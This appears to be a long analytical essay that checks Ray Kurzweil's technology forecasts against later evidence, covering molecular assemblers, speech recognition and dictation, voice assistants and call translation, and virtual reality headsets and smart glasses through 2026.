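When Smalley and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley changed his argument. He said that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could make only the sorts of things living cells make, which rules out steel and silicon chips. If they worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use, because pushing two molecules together does not usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler answered that machines could guide molecules along chosen paths without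 enzymes or a solvent, and that his more recent designs were for desktop factories with no free-roaming robots.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. Bonding one molecule to one atom falls far short of a repeatable series of reactions that builds a useful object, and nobody had demonstrated such a series with the hard materials Drexler had in mind. At the least, the debate shows that the consensus Kurzweil had described to Congress eight months earlier did not exist.

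The bill before the 2003 hearing, as summarized by the U.S. House Committee on Science (2003), required the National Academy of Sciences to review federal nanotechnology research every three years. The final law, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, also called for an independent study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, published the study in 2006. The council accepted that researchers could calculate in theory what such systems might do, but concluded that no one could reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to practice.

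The Council did not call assemblers impossible. But its conclusion leaves no basis for a date, and Kurzweil had given one.

### What researchers have built

The most successful molecular machines have come from chemistry and biology rather than from Drexler's miniature engineering. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work that included molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, which uses the pairing rules of DNA to make strands assemble into chosen shapes. *The slow road to digital matter*, on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, contrasts Drexler's approach with these, which follow the way biology works in the warm, wet conditions of a cell. DNA nanotechnology has produced structures to a digital specification, though only from a narrow range of materials.

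A DNA device tested in mice in 2018 comes close to part of Kurzweil's description of nanobots. Researchers rolled a sheet of DNA around a clotting enzyme and designed the sheet to open when it met a protein found on the blood vessels of tumors. The exposed enzyme then formed clots that blocked the vessels. The device sensed a target and acted on it, but it drifted with the blood and could do only one thing.

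Nanoparticle medicines are simpler and far more common. US regulators approved Doxil, a cancer drug inside tiny spheres of fat, in 1995, four years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The main COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 used fatty particles about 100 nm across to carry RNA into cells, and people have received billions of doses. These medicines are nanotechnology in Kurzweil's broad sense, but the particles contain no motors or computers, and drug makers produce them by mixing ingredients under controlled conditions.

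The closest thing to a shrunken robot appeared in December 2025, when researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced a programmable swimming robot with its own processor and temperature sensor. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometers, roughly 33,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. At Kurzweil's rate, volume falls 176-fold per decade, so a version the size of a blood cell would arrive in about 2045, after his 30 years end in 2033. The robot also gets its power from light, which doesn't reach most of the bloodstream.

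### Why the size curve could not date an assembler

Chip makers print features with light and chemicals, and as the features became smaller, the machines that print them became larger. The most advanced ones, made by the Dutch company ASML, weigh more than 100 tons. An assembler, by contrast, must itself be a molecular machine, so chip factories could follow Kurzweil's curve exactly for decades without bringing anyone closer to building one.

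Another explanation for the slow progress, from Drexler's supporters, is that US funding agencies spent their nanotechnology budgets on materials and electronics and very little on assemblers. More money might have produced more results. But DNA nanotechnology also began as one scientist's unusual project and attracted money as its experiments worked, so a lack of early funding is probably not the whole explanation.

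A forecaster would have needed records of how well machines could build with molecules, such as how many reactions they could perform in a row and how often they made mistakes. Suppose that an object takes a million steps to build and that each step fails with probability p. The chance of a perfect object is

(1 − p)^1,000,000

An assembler that makes one error per thousand steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. The chance is 37 percent with one error per million steps and 90 percent with one per ten million. A machine that could check and repair its work would tolerate more errors, but someone would have to measure how many. If error rates had been falling tenfold every five years, a forecaster could have extended that trend to estimate when assemblers would become practical, but in 1999 there was no assembler whose errors anyone could count.

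## Speech as the main way to use a computer

Unlike molecular assemblers, speech recognition programs existed in 1999, and engineers, including Kurzweil, had been counting their mistakes for decades. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) recalls starting a company in 1982 to build a voice-operated word processor. The company sold a system for medical reports in 1985 and a dictation program for Windows in 1994. While he was writing the book, personal computers became fast enough to follow continuous speech, so he dictated the rest of it. He knew this technology better than almost any other forecaster, yet by his own grading, his forecasts about speech recognition were his least accurate.

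### What Kurzweil forecast

In the 1990 book, Kurzweil expected that computers would "type our letters and reports" and that schoolchildren would talk with their laptops, which would still have keyboards. The book's timeline put translating telephones in the early 2000s. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil made stronger claims about use and gave particular years for them. He graded the ones for 2009 in his 2010 review.

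| Forecast | Date | Kurzweil's verdict in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers type people's letters and reports | 21st century | None (he reprinted the passage without a grade) |
| Dictation produces most text and is far more accurate than human transcriptionists | 2009 | Partly correct (wrong where the forecast mentions only use) |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | Correct |
| Spoken interfaces for routine purchases and inquiries are ubiquitous, often with an animated character | 2009 | Partly correct |
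| People commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages | 2009 | Essentially correct |
| Keyboards are rare, and people mostly use computers through speech and gestures | 2019 | None (the date was still nine years away) |

Kurzweil's verdict on keyboards depends on counting cameras and music players as portable computers. It also counts touchscreen phones, although people type on them with on-screen keyboards.

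The verdict on translating telephones is generous too. By Kurzweil's own account, nobody could buy one as of June 2009. His best example from later that year was Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated only between Spanish and English until 2010. He said it became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there, but gave no figures for how many people kept using it. Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that anyone who had built a business in the 1990s around widespread speech translation could be in trouble.

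### How a computer takes dictation

A dictation program cuts the sound from the microphone into slices about a hundredth of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. It then looks for the words that most probably produced those measurements. If A is the sound and W a possible sequence of words, the classic method is to find the W with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

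The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which lets the program choose between "their" and "there". With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ten-word sentence has 20,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴³, possible transcripts, so the program can examine only the most promising ones. The program also has to add punctuation and distinguish dictated text from commands such as "delete that".

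According to Kurzweil's timeline, a speech recognition system in 1987 could offer only one of three features: a large vocabulary, continuous speech or recognition of any speaker. Without continuous speech, the user had to pause after every word. *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, a review from a few years later, describes prototypes that understood any speaker in real time with vocabularies of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but it also says the technology would not be broadly useful until researchers knew much more about how people talk to computers.

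Cheaper computing removed many of the early limits. In the mid-1990s, Kurzweil's general-purpose program cost $695 and ran on an ordinary PC with a 90-megahertz processor and 16 megabytes of memory. A few years earlier, it had needed special hardware. Kurzweil said that speech recognition needed a lot of speed and memory, and he was right that affordable PCs would soon have enough of both for continuous dictation.

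### Word error rates from 1995 to 2026

Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate. If a transcript has S wrong words, D missing words and I added words, and the speaker said N words, the rate is

(S + D + I) / N

One of the longest records comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that researchers recorded in the early 1990s.

| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard |
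|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The error rate fell by a factor of about eight in 22 years, halving roughly every seven years. If the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it grew about 2,000-fold over the same period. So accuracy improved roughly exponentially, but far more slowly than the hardware, and the pace varied. Between 1995 and 2004 the error rate halved every six years. Extending that trend would have put IBM at 8 percent in about 2010, five years before it reached that rate.

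Progress sped up again in 2011, when a Microsoft team replaced part of its recognizer with a deep neural network and cut errors on telephone speech by about a third. Training such networks takes a lot of computing, which graphics processors had made affordable, so the hardware trend contributed to the improvement. But hardware had kept getting cheaper through the 2000s while recognition improved slowly, and Kurzweil could not have predicted from price curves when someone would find the better method.

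Professional transcribers got 5.9 percent of the words wrong when Microsoft gave them the Switchboard recordings in 2016, and IBM later measured 5.1 percent with more careful transcribers. On this test, software caught up with people in 2016 or 2017, seven or eight years after Kurzweil had expected it to be far ahead. Software probably reached human accuracy at dictation sooner, because people speak more clearly when dictating to a machine than in conversation.

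By 2026 speech recognition was excellent in good conditions and uneven elsewhere. In March, the Canadian company Cohere released a model that had an average error rate of 5.4 percent across eight English test sets, the best result on a widely used public ranking at the time. It got about 1 percent of the words wrong in clearly read audiobooks, 8 percent in recorded meetings and 11 percent in companies' calls with investors. Accuracy has also depended on the speaker. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested recognizers from five large companies and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black Americans and 19 percent for white Americans.

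### The cost of correcting mistakes

Someone who dictates also has to fix the errors. Suppose that a person speaks s words a minute, that the program gets a fraction e of them wrong, and that each correction takes c minutes. Each finished word then takes 1/s + ec minutes, so the true speed is

s / (1 + s × e × c)

At 150 words a minute, with 5 percent errors and ten seconds per correction, this gives

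150 / (1 + 150 × 0.05 × 1/6) ≈ 67 words a minute

Someone who dictates 150 words per minute and spends ten seconds fixing each error produces about 67 words per minute with 5 percent errors and 120 with 1 percent. Even 67 is faster than most people type, so a 5 percent error rate would not have ruled out dictation if people could fix each error in ten seconds, but in the 1990s it usually took them longer.

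Karat and colleagues (1999) measured this with the three leading dictation programs. In a single session, 24 people trained a program to their voice, practiced, and then copied and composed texts. They copied 13.6 correct words a minute by voice and 32.5 by keyboard, and composed 7.8 by voice and 19 by keyboard. Four of the researchers also used each program for ten sessions of real work, and their copying speed by voice reached 25.1 words a minute. These practiced, motivated users dictated nearly twice as fast as the first group, but still more slowly than the first group typed.

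Human Factors International, a consulting firm that summarized the study, notes that the fastest users spoke 107 words a minute but produced only about 25 after corrections. Corrections therefore added 1.8 seconds per word. If the program got one word in twenty wrong, each error took about 37 seconds to fix.

Corrections took so long partly because they caused new errors. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, report that 32 percent of the corrections in Karat's study repaired damage from an earlier correction. For example, the program might type a command into the text instead of carrying it out. Users most often tried to fix a word by saying it again, which worked less than half the time. Beginners needed an average of 7.3 steps to correct an error, and experienced users needed 3.5.

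Larson and Mowatt, who worked at Microsoft, then asked twelve people who had never used dictation software to dictate a 90-word paragraph four times, correcting it in a different way each time. One of the three programs tested was a later version of Voice Xpress, which Kurzweil had used to dictate his book. Dictating the paragraph took 53 seconds on average, or 102 words a minute, but correcting it took 544 seconds, which brought the speed down to about 10 words a minute. People needed 17 minutes when they selected the misrecognized words by voice, and just over five with the fastest method, which was to click letters on an on-screen keyboard with a mouse. The test exaggerates the problem, because Larson and Mowatt deliberately used a poor microphone to produce more errors. But a literature review, *User performance with speech recognition* (2001), found a similar gap between the 150 words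 a minute that the programs seemed to offer and the 8 to 30 that users achieved.

Kurzweil put his own speaking speed at about a hundred words a minute, but said he got fewer words than that written because he changed his mind a lot.

### Speaking and thinking at the same time

Changing one's mind slows dictation even when recognition is good. In *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, by Murray, Arnott and colleagues, the recognizer was a person at a shorthand machine. Half of the participants knew this, and the other half believed they were talking to a computer. The participants composed documents at 7.9 words a minute, almost exactly the speed at which Karat's beginners composed with real software, although the tasks were different. Only 38 percent of the words they spoke appeared in the final text. Better recognition could have done little for them, but better editing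 tools might have helped, because they had only simple commands like those on an office dictating machine.

One explanation, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave in *The limits of speech recognition* (2000), is that speaking uses the same short-term and working memory that people use to solve problems and plan sentences. Moving the hands uses much less of it, so people can plan the next phrase while still typing the current one. Shneiderman also considered speech slow to listen to and hard to review or edit, but he thought it worked well for recorded messages, alerts in busy places, and people who were blind or could not easily use their hands.

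If Shneiderman was right, dictation would remain unattractive for much writing even if it made no errors. Later evidence partly supports him. In 2020, researchers at the universities of Waterloo and Lille compared speech with typing on a smartphone, both for copying messages and for composing them. Speech was faster in both tasks, but its lead was smaller when people were composing. People also rated speech as less demanding by most measures when copying, but only in physical effort when composing. The messages were short, however, and typing is slower on a phone than on a full-sized keyboard. Shneiderman's argument applies most strongly to long documents, where a writer has more to plan and rearrange.

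### Faster than typing on a phone

By the mid-2010s, better speech recognition had reversed Karat's result on phones. Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and the Chinese company Baidu had 32 people copy short phrases on an iPhone in a quiet laboratory, half in English and half in Mandarin. Including the time spent on corrections, English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, while Mandarin speakers entered 123 by voice and 43 by keyboard. Across both languages, speech produced about half as many errors during entry but left slightly more in the finished text, 1.3 percent against 0.8 percent.

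The test conditions were nearly ideal for speech, since the phrases were short, the room was quiet, and nobody had to decide what to say. The test also suited typing, because the participants were young and practiced. In a 2019 study of 37,000 volunteers, people typed an average of 36 words a minute on their phones. The gap between speech and typing is even wider in a virtual reality headset, where users have to tap letters in the air. One group wrote 11 words a minute with such a keyboard and 28 when they could speak and then correct the text.

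By 2016, dictating short messages on small devices was about three times as fast as typing them, and the software was free on nearly every smartphone. Most people still typed their messages, so speed alone did not determine which method they used.

### Privacy, noise and other people

One reason is that other people can hear what the user says. In 2016 the market research firm Creative Strategies asked Americans where they used voice assistants, programs such as Apple's Siri that answer spoken requests. About half said in the car and 39 percent at home, while only 6 percent said in public and 1.3 percent at work. A fifth of those who had never used an assistant said they felt uncomfortable talking to their technology, especially in public. In a 2015 experiment at California State University, Long Beach, people were more reluctant to enter private information into a phone by voice than by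 keyboard, and more reluctant in public than in private.

Speech also disturbs the people nearby. Psychologists at Cornell found in 2010 that people did worse at tasks that required attention when they overheard one side of a phone conversation, but not when they heard both sides or a monologue. They suggested that listeners cannot help trying to predict the half they can't hear. Steady dictation is a monologue, so it may distract colleagues less than spoken exchanges with a computer whose answers only the user can see.

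Noise causes errors as well as annoyance. In a 2018 contest to transcribe conversations at real dinner parties from microphones around the room, the best system got 46 percent of the words wrong. Recognition in noise has improved since then, and a phone close to the mouth makes the task much easier. But better recognition doesn't stop other passengers on a train from overhearing. Software that understands whispering might, if people were willing to whisper to their phones among strangers.

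### Dictation in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil's forecast that people would create most text by dictation was still false in 2026. Keyboards, which he expected to be rare in 2019, are still common. Companies shipped more than 250 million personal computers in 2025, nearly all of them for use with a keyboard, and phones still display a keyboard when someone starts to write.

Medicine is the main exception. When Microsoft agreed to buy Nuance, the maker of the Dragon dictation programs, in 2021, it said that 55 percent of American physicians and 75 percent of radiologists used Nuance's products. Radiologists have their own rooms, keep their eyes on an image while they report on it, and were dictating to human transcriptionists long before the software existed. The software replaced the transcriptionists' typing, so radiologists did not have to give up a keyboard or learn to compose aloud. Kurzweil's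 early company had concentrated on medical reports, and his forecast might have been close to right if he had limited it to people who already dictated.

Doctors have since begun to use software that listens to their conversations with patients and drafts the notes, so they don't have to dictate them. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, more than 7,000 physicians used such software in about 2.5 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024.

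Interest in ordinary dictation has also revived. Newer programs use language models to remove hesitations, add punctuation and apply a speaker's changes of mind, doing some of the editing that slowed earlier users. Wispr, a start-up that sells one, had raised $81 million by November 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic began adding spoken input to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. People can ramble when they give instructions to an AI model, because their words only have to convey the request, not read well as prose.

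The same models make Kurzweil's forecast harder to fulfill. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that by late 2024 AI was writing about half of the new articles in a large sample from the web, though the figure is uncertain because programs that detect AI writing make mistakes. If software composes a large share of all text, people could dictate most of what they write themselves and still not create the majority of text by speaking.

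### Voice assistants and spoken conversation

Kurzweil did better with his forecast of spoken interfaces for routine matters, although it came true late. He expected them to be precise but confined to specific tasks, which describes the assistants of the 2010s fairly well. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa, the assistant in its Echo speakers, in 2014. By early 2025 Amazon had sold about 600 million Alexa devices. The research firm eMarketer estimated that about 154 million Americans, a little under half the population, used a voice assistant that year. "Ubiquitous" was a fair description of the technology by the late 2010s, roughly ten years after Kurzweil's date.

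Kurzweil had forecast that people would make purchases and reservations by voice, but Alexa's users mostly asked for music, timers and the weather. In 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2 percent of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice that year, a figure Amazon disputed. Shoppers usually want to compare prices and pictures, which is much faster on a screen than by listening to a list. The animated characters he forecast mostly did not appear either. Few users seem to mind that Alexa and Siri have no faces.

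Computers became much better at spoken conversation after 2023, when OpenAI let users talk to ChatGPT. Later versions could respond about as quickly as a person and let the user interrupt. Google said in May 2025 that conversations with Gemini Live, its spoken AI service, were on average five times as long as typed ones, but this does not show what share of all AI use is spoken. In February 2026 Amazon opened Alexa+, which uses large language models, to everyone in the United States.

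Kurzweil's larger forecast, that by 2019 people would usually operate computers with speech and gestures, was false then and still false in 2026, unless every tap on a touchscreen counts as a gesture. Technology caused some of the delay, since computers could not hold a free-ranging conversation until several years after 2019. But the forecast also depended on people preferring to talk once computers could understand them, and for many tasks they have good reason not to. Tapping a name in a list is quicker than saying it, and an office full of people talking to their computers would be unpleasant to work in.

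Many people are willing to talk to their phones. In 2022 WhatsApp said that its users sent an average of seven billion voice messages a day. Shneiderman had considered recorded messages a suitable use of speech, and these need no correction because the listener is a person who can understand a hesitation or a mumbled word.

### Translating telephones

A translating telephone has to recognize a sentence, translate it and speak the result, so an error in the first step carries into the next two. If recognition and translation were each right for 90 percent of sentences, with independent errors, only 81 percent of sentences would come through correctly. One reviewer of the 1990 book complained that Kurzweil had overlooked how difficult the task was.

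In the 1999 version of his forecast, as summarized by The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years an English speaker could talk on the phone and a friend would hear Japanese in the speaker's own voice. Microsoft released a trial version of spoken translation for Skype calls in 2014, at first only for English and Spanish. Samsung built call translation into its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024. In August 2025 Google introduced the Pixel 10, which translates calls between English and several other languages, including Japanese, in a voice that resembles the speaker's. Apple added live translation to phone calls and to some of its AirPods earphones the following month. The capability Kurzweil described had become an ordinary feature of new phones about 16 years later than he predicted.

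It is harder to say whether people commonly use call translation. Google said in 2025 that people translated about a trillion words a month with its products, but that total includes typed text and photographs of signs and menus. Most people seldom need to phone someone they share no language with, so even if call translation worked perfectly, people who have it might use it only a few times a year.

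## Virtual reality and displays in glasses

Kurzweil already owned a dictation program when he forecast that people would dictate to their computers, but his forecasts of virtual reality, in which a computer-generated scene surrounds the user, depended on devices that nobody had yet built. Companies have since built some of them, but in 2026 no one could buy the light glasses with sharp displays that he expected people to wear all day in 2019, and convincing simulated touch was even further off.

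### What Kurzweil forecast

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were fairly cautious. He expected some people to use glasses with a laser display and games to routinely surround players with sights and sounds, but he thought simulated touch would still be unsatisfactory. In his February 2005 talk he went much further, saying that by 2010 "images will be written directly to our retina, providing full-immersion virtual reality". Marcott (2010), in *Prediction*, reports that he expected most of these trends to mature only in 2029. *The Singularity Is Near*, published later in 2005, added a forecast of displays in contact lenses by 2010.

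His forecasts for 2019 were bolder. He predicted that people would routinely wear glasses or contact lenses with three-dimensional displays too sharp for the eye to see the pixels, and would use them as their main way of interacting with computers and with people in other places. He also expected convincing simulated touch to be widely available, though users would have to enter a booth to feel it.

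Kurzweil used "full immersion" in more than one sense. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview with Kirkpatrick (2000), he dated full-immersion, shared virtual reality to 2030 and expected nanobots to provide it. The 2010 version covered only sight and sound.

If the 2009 forecast required only that display glasses exist and have some users, as Kurzweil argued, it predicted little that was new. Sony had sold a head-mounted display called the Glasstron since 1996, and a few years earlier researchers at the University of Washington had built a laser display that drew on the retina.

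Kurzweil marked the 2010 forecasts of retinal displays and full immersion as essentially correct. He conceded that the forecast of retinal displays could imply they would be in common use, which they were not, but he expected games to make them common within a couple of years. His evidence included 3D televisions and Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that tracks a player's body. Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017, and the last big manufacturers of 3D televisions dropped them the same year.

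He also cited video glasses from Vuzix, an American company, which showed the equivalent of a 67-inch screen ten feet away. The diagonal of that screen covers an angle of

2 × arctan(33.5 / 120) ≈ 31 degrees

People see about 200 degrees from side to side, so the wearer was watching a television in a dark room.

### The five statements that every assessor rejected

The five statements about 2019 that all the volunteers marked false were these:

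- Phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, which the callers see through displays at their eyes.
- A person can be fooled about whether someone else is physically present or is a projection.
- An all-enveloping simulation of touch is widely available and fully convincing.
- People commonly use these technologies for medical examinations and for sex with real or simulated partners.
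- People often prefer virtual sex even when a human partner is nearby.

Each of these forecasts requires a simulated person who seems to be in the room, and the last three also require touch. Four of them are about how widely people use the technology. The second requires only that the illusion be possible, and it failed too. The assessors did not need to consider whether people wanted such things, because the technology did not work well enough to offer them.

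### Enough pixels

A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so a display needs about 60 pixels per degree to look as sharp as the world does. For a view 100 degrees wide and 100 degrees high, that comes to

60 × 100 = 6,000 pixels in each direction

6,000 × 6,000 = 36 million pixels for each eye

Even this estimate may be too low. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge and Meta measured the finest black-and-white detail people can see and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree. A display that matched it would need about 88 million pixels for each eye.

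| Headset | Launched | Price | Pixels per eye | Width of view | Pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Research V8 | 1998 | about $12,000 | 640 × 480 | about 50° | 13 |
| Oculus Rift | 2016 | $599 | 1,080 × 1,200 | about 90° | 12 |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | October 2025 | $1,799 | 3,552 × 3,840 | 109° | 33 |
| Needed for normal eyesight | – | – | 6,000 × 6,000 | 100° | 60 |

The V8 was a laboratory headset from about the time Kurzweil was writing, and the Galaxy XR was among the sharpest consumer headsets at the start of 2026. The last column gives the average number of pixels per degree across the view. Between 1998 and 2016 the price fell by 95 percent, but the picture became no sharper because designers used the extra pixels to widen the view.

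Progress was faster after 2016, partly because manufacturers learned to build tiny displays directly on silicon wafers. The number of pixels per eye grew more than tenfold in nine years, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a headset would reach 36 million pixels per eye in about 2029. Two headsets are weak evidence of a trend, but Kurzweil's forecast looks about ten years early on this requirement.

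The computer also has to fill all those pixels. At 90 images a second, two eyes need about 6.5 billion pixels a second, or 13 times as many as a 4K television showing 60. Since computing in 2019 was far more expensive than Kurzweil had forecast, this could have delayed him by many years. But people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. A headset that tracks the eyes can draw a central patch 20 degrees across at full sharpness and the rest at 10 pixels per degree:

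1,200² + 1,000² ≈ 2.4 million pixels

That is about a fifteenth of the full 36 million pixels. The display still needs all of them because the user may look anywhere, but the processor no longer has to compute every one in detail.

### A wide view through thin glass

A headset can put a screen and a thick lens in front of each eye, but glasses have to let the wearer see the real world. Most recent designs for glasses therefore put a projector in the frame and send its light through a waveguide, a thin sheet of glass or plastic that carries the image sideways and releases it toward the eye. The waveguide's maximum field of view depends largely on how strongly its material bends light, and faster chips don't change that.

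Meta's first glasses with a display went on sale in the United States in September 2025 for $799. They show a picture to the right eye only. The picture is sharp, at 42 pixels per degree, but it measures just 20 degrees from corner to corner, so it looks no bigger than a small tablet held at arm's length. A year earlier Meta had shown Orion, a prototype with a view of about 70 degrees and lenses of silicon carbide, a crystal that bends light more strongly than glass. Each pair reportedly cost about $10,000 to make.

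The laser that Kurzweil described has had less success. A narrow beam enters the pupil only while the eye is in the right place, so the picture can vanish when the wearer looks aside or the glasses slip. Intel showed laser glasses in February 2018 and abandoned them two months later. The Canadian start-up North began selling a pair called Focals in 2019, measuring each customer's head before the sale. Google bought the company in 2020, ended sales and disabled the glasses already sold.

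Contact lenses are even harder, because the display, radio and battery have to fit on the eye. In 2010 one commenter quoted by Marcott allowed Kurzweil up to two years' delay, partly because University of Washington researchers had announced a contact lens with a built-in display. In 2022 the chief executive of Mojo Vision, a Californian start-up, wore a working prototype in one eye. The company laid off most of its staff in January 2023 and stopped developing the lens.

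### Delay, focus and sickness

When a user turns, the image has to move the opposite way at once or the virtual world seems to swim. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second and the picture arrives 20 milliseconds late, everything is

100 × 0.02 = 2 degrees

out of place, or about four times the width of the full moon. Headset designers usually aim for less than 20 milliseconds. Here cheaper computing helps directly, because faster processors and screens shorten the delay, and software can predict where the head will be when the image appears.

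Focus is an optical problem. To look at something close, people turn their eyes inward and also change the shape of the lenses inside them. With eyes 63 millimeters apart, looking at an object 30 centimeters away requires an angle between the two lines of sight of

2 × arctan(31.5 / 300) ≈ 12 degrees

A headset can produce this by showing each eye a slightly different picture. But the light still comes from a screen that its lenses place at a fixed distance, say two meters. Opticians measure focus in diopters, which are one divided by the distance in meters, so the mismatch is

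1/0.3 − 1/2 ≈ 2.8 diopters

Viewers usually tolerate a mismatch of about half a diopter between the distance at which their eyes focus and the distance at which they converge. In a 2008 experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, people reported more tired eyes when the two distances differed than when a special display made them match. Meta has built prototypes that track the eyes and adjust the focus, but no mass-market headset did this by the start of 2026. The mismatch causes little trouble with distant scenery, but it does cause trouble with a book, a tool or another person's face at close range, which is what Kurzweil expected users to look at.

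Sickness has another cause that better displays may not remove. Someone who sits in a chair and walks down a virtual corridor sees movement that the inner ear doesn't detect. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested this in two experiments published in 2017. In each, 36 people sat and played a game for up to 15 minutes on a developers' version of the Oculus Rift. In the first game, players tilted their heads to roll a ball through a maze, and 22 percent reported motion sickness. In the second, they walked through a virtual building, and 56 percent reported it (14 of the 18 women and 6 of the 18 men).

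The participants were few and the headset was an early model, so these rates do not apply to everyone who uses virtual reality today. A later study traced much of the difference between the sexes to headsets that could not adjust to eyes set close together. But the gap between the two games shows that sickness depends heavily on what the user does. Designers can avoid sickness by letting players move only as far as they physically walk, but that rules out much of what Kurzweil predicted users would do, such as hang-gliding in a virtual Grand Canyon.

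The US Army, whose retinal displays Kurzweil had cited in 2010, had similar problems. In 2021 it agreed to spend up to $22 billion over ten years on a version of Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that adds virtual images to the wearer's surroundings. Soldiers who tested it in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours. Microsoft stopped making the civilian HoloLens in 2024 and handed the Army project to another company, Anduril, in 2025.

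### Weight, heat and batteries

Ordinary glasses weigh perhaps 30 grams. Apple's Vision Pro, which went on sale in 2024 for $3,499, weighs nearly a kilogram with its battery and runs for about two hours, as indi.ca points out. The battery holds 36 watt-hours, so the headset uses about 18 watts.

Suppose that glasses can carry a 10-gram battery and have to last eight hours. At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, typical of good lithium-ion cells, the battery holds 2.5 watt-hours, which allows

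2.5 / 8 ≈ 0.3 watts

The Vision Pro's functions would have to run on about a sixtieth of the power to fit into glasses. That cut would also solve most of the heat problem, since a frame resting on the skin gets uncomfortably warm if it gives off much more than a watt.

Better batteries alone will not close the gap soon. Lithium-ion cells store roughly three times as much energy per kilogram as they did when Sony first sold them in 1991. The energy efficiency of chips has improved much faster. If the energy used per calculation halved every two and a half years, a sixtyfold cut would take about 15 years. That would close the gap only if the chips used all the power, but the display, cameras and radio use some too. The display also has to be bright enough to see in sunlight, however efficient the processor is.

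Designers can move the processor and battery into a pocket, as Apple did with the battery and Meta did with Orion's main processor. The wearer then has something else to carry and charge.

### Touch

Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's What the Future of Haptic Technology Looks (Or Rather, Feels) Like* distinguishes two kinds of sensation that a simulation has to produce. Nerves in the skin detect pressure, friction and temperature, while nerves in the muscles, tendons and joints detect position and force. A glove can imitate skin sensations by pressing on the fingertips, but position and force are harder to imitate because a virtual wall has to stop the whole arm, and a device worn only on the hand has nothing to push against.

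Some devices can simulate touch in limited ways. A Stanford group built a handheld device called Grabity that makes a virtual block seem to have weight. In 2022, HaptX, an American company, began taking orders for gloves that press on the skin with small pockets of air and hold the fingers back. They cost about $5,500 a pair plus a subscription. The user also has to carry the air supply, and neither the gloves nor Grabity could simulate a hug.

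The main obstacle to simulating touch across the whole body has been mechanical rather than computational. In 2007 Novint sold a game controller whose grip pushed back against the hand, and Kurzweil noted that it updated its motors about 1,000 times a second. That is fast enough to make a virtual surface feel solid, but only at a single point. Covering the body would take thousands of small motors or valves, each with moving parts, and the user would have to climb into the device.

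Kurzweil had applied for patents on a way around the problem. In his system, each partner touches a mannequin that stands in for the other person, while a headset shows that person's image in its place. The mannequin would give users a solid body to push against, but each of them would need to own a life-sized robot.

### Headset and smart-glasses sales

The research firm IDC counted 11.2 million headsets shipped in 2021, when many people were at home because of the pandemic and Meta was selling its Quest 2 for $299. Sales then fell. *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports IDC's finding that global shipments of smart glasses rose 35.3% year over year in the second quarter of 2026.

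| Type of device | Shipments, April–June 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual and mixed reality headsets | 548,000 | −23.3% |
| Glasses with displays | 505,000 | +75.7% |
| Glasses with speakers, some with cameras, but no display | 2,494,000 | +54% |
| Total | 3,547,000 | +35.3% |

Mixed reality headsets use cameras to show the wearer's surroundings with virtual objects added. Many glasses with displays act mainly as a private monitor for a phone or games console, much like the Vuzix pair of 2010.

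Sales of glasses are therefore growing quickly while sales of headsets decline, but most of the glasses lack the display Kurzweil forecast. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, used a narrower definition from the research firm Counterpoint and found that 96 percent of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of the year had no display. Meta made 94 percent of those, according to Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Owners use them to take photos, listen to music, make calls and ask an AI assistant questions. Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, reports that sales kept rising despite months of public criticism of Meta's glasses.

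This growth may slow. IDC's totals imply that shipments of all these devices rose about 130 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 35 percent in the second, when China had its first decline, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Chinese sales of glasses with built-in displays more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, but they are still small for a country of 1.4 billion people. 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) puts the whole Chinese consumer market at 240,000 devices for that quarter, of which about a third, or some 80,000, were glasses with built-in displays.

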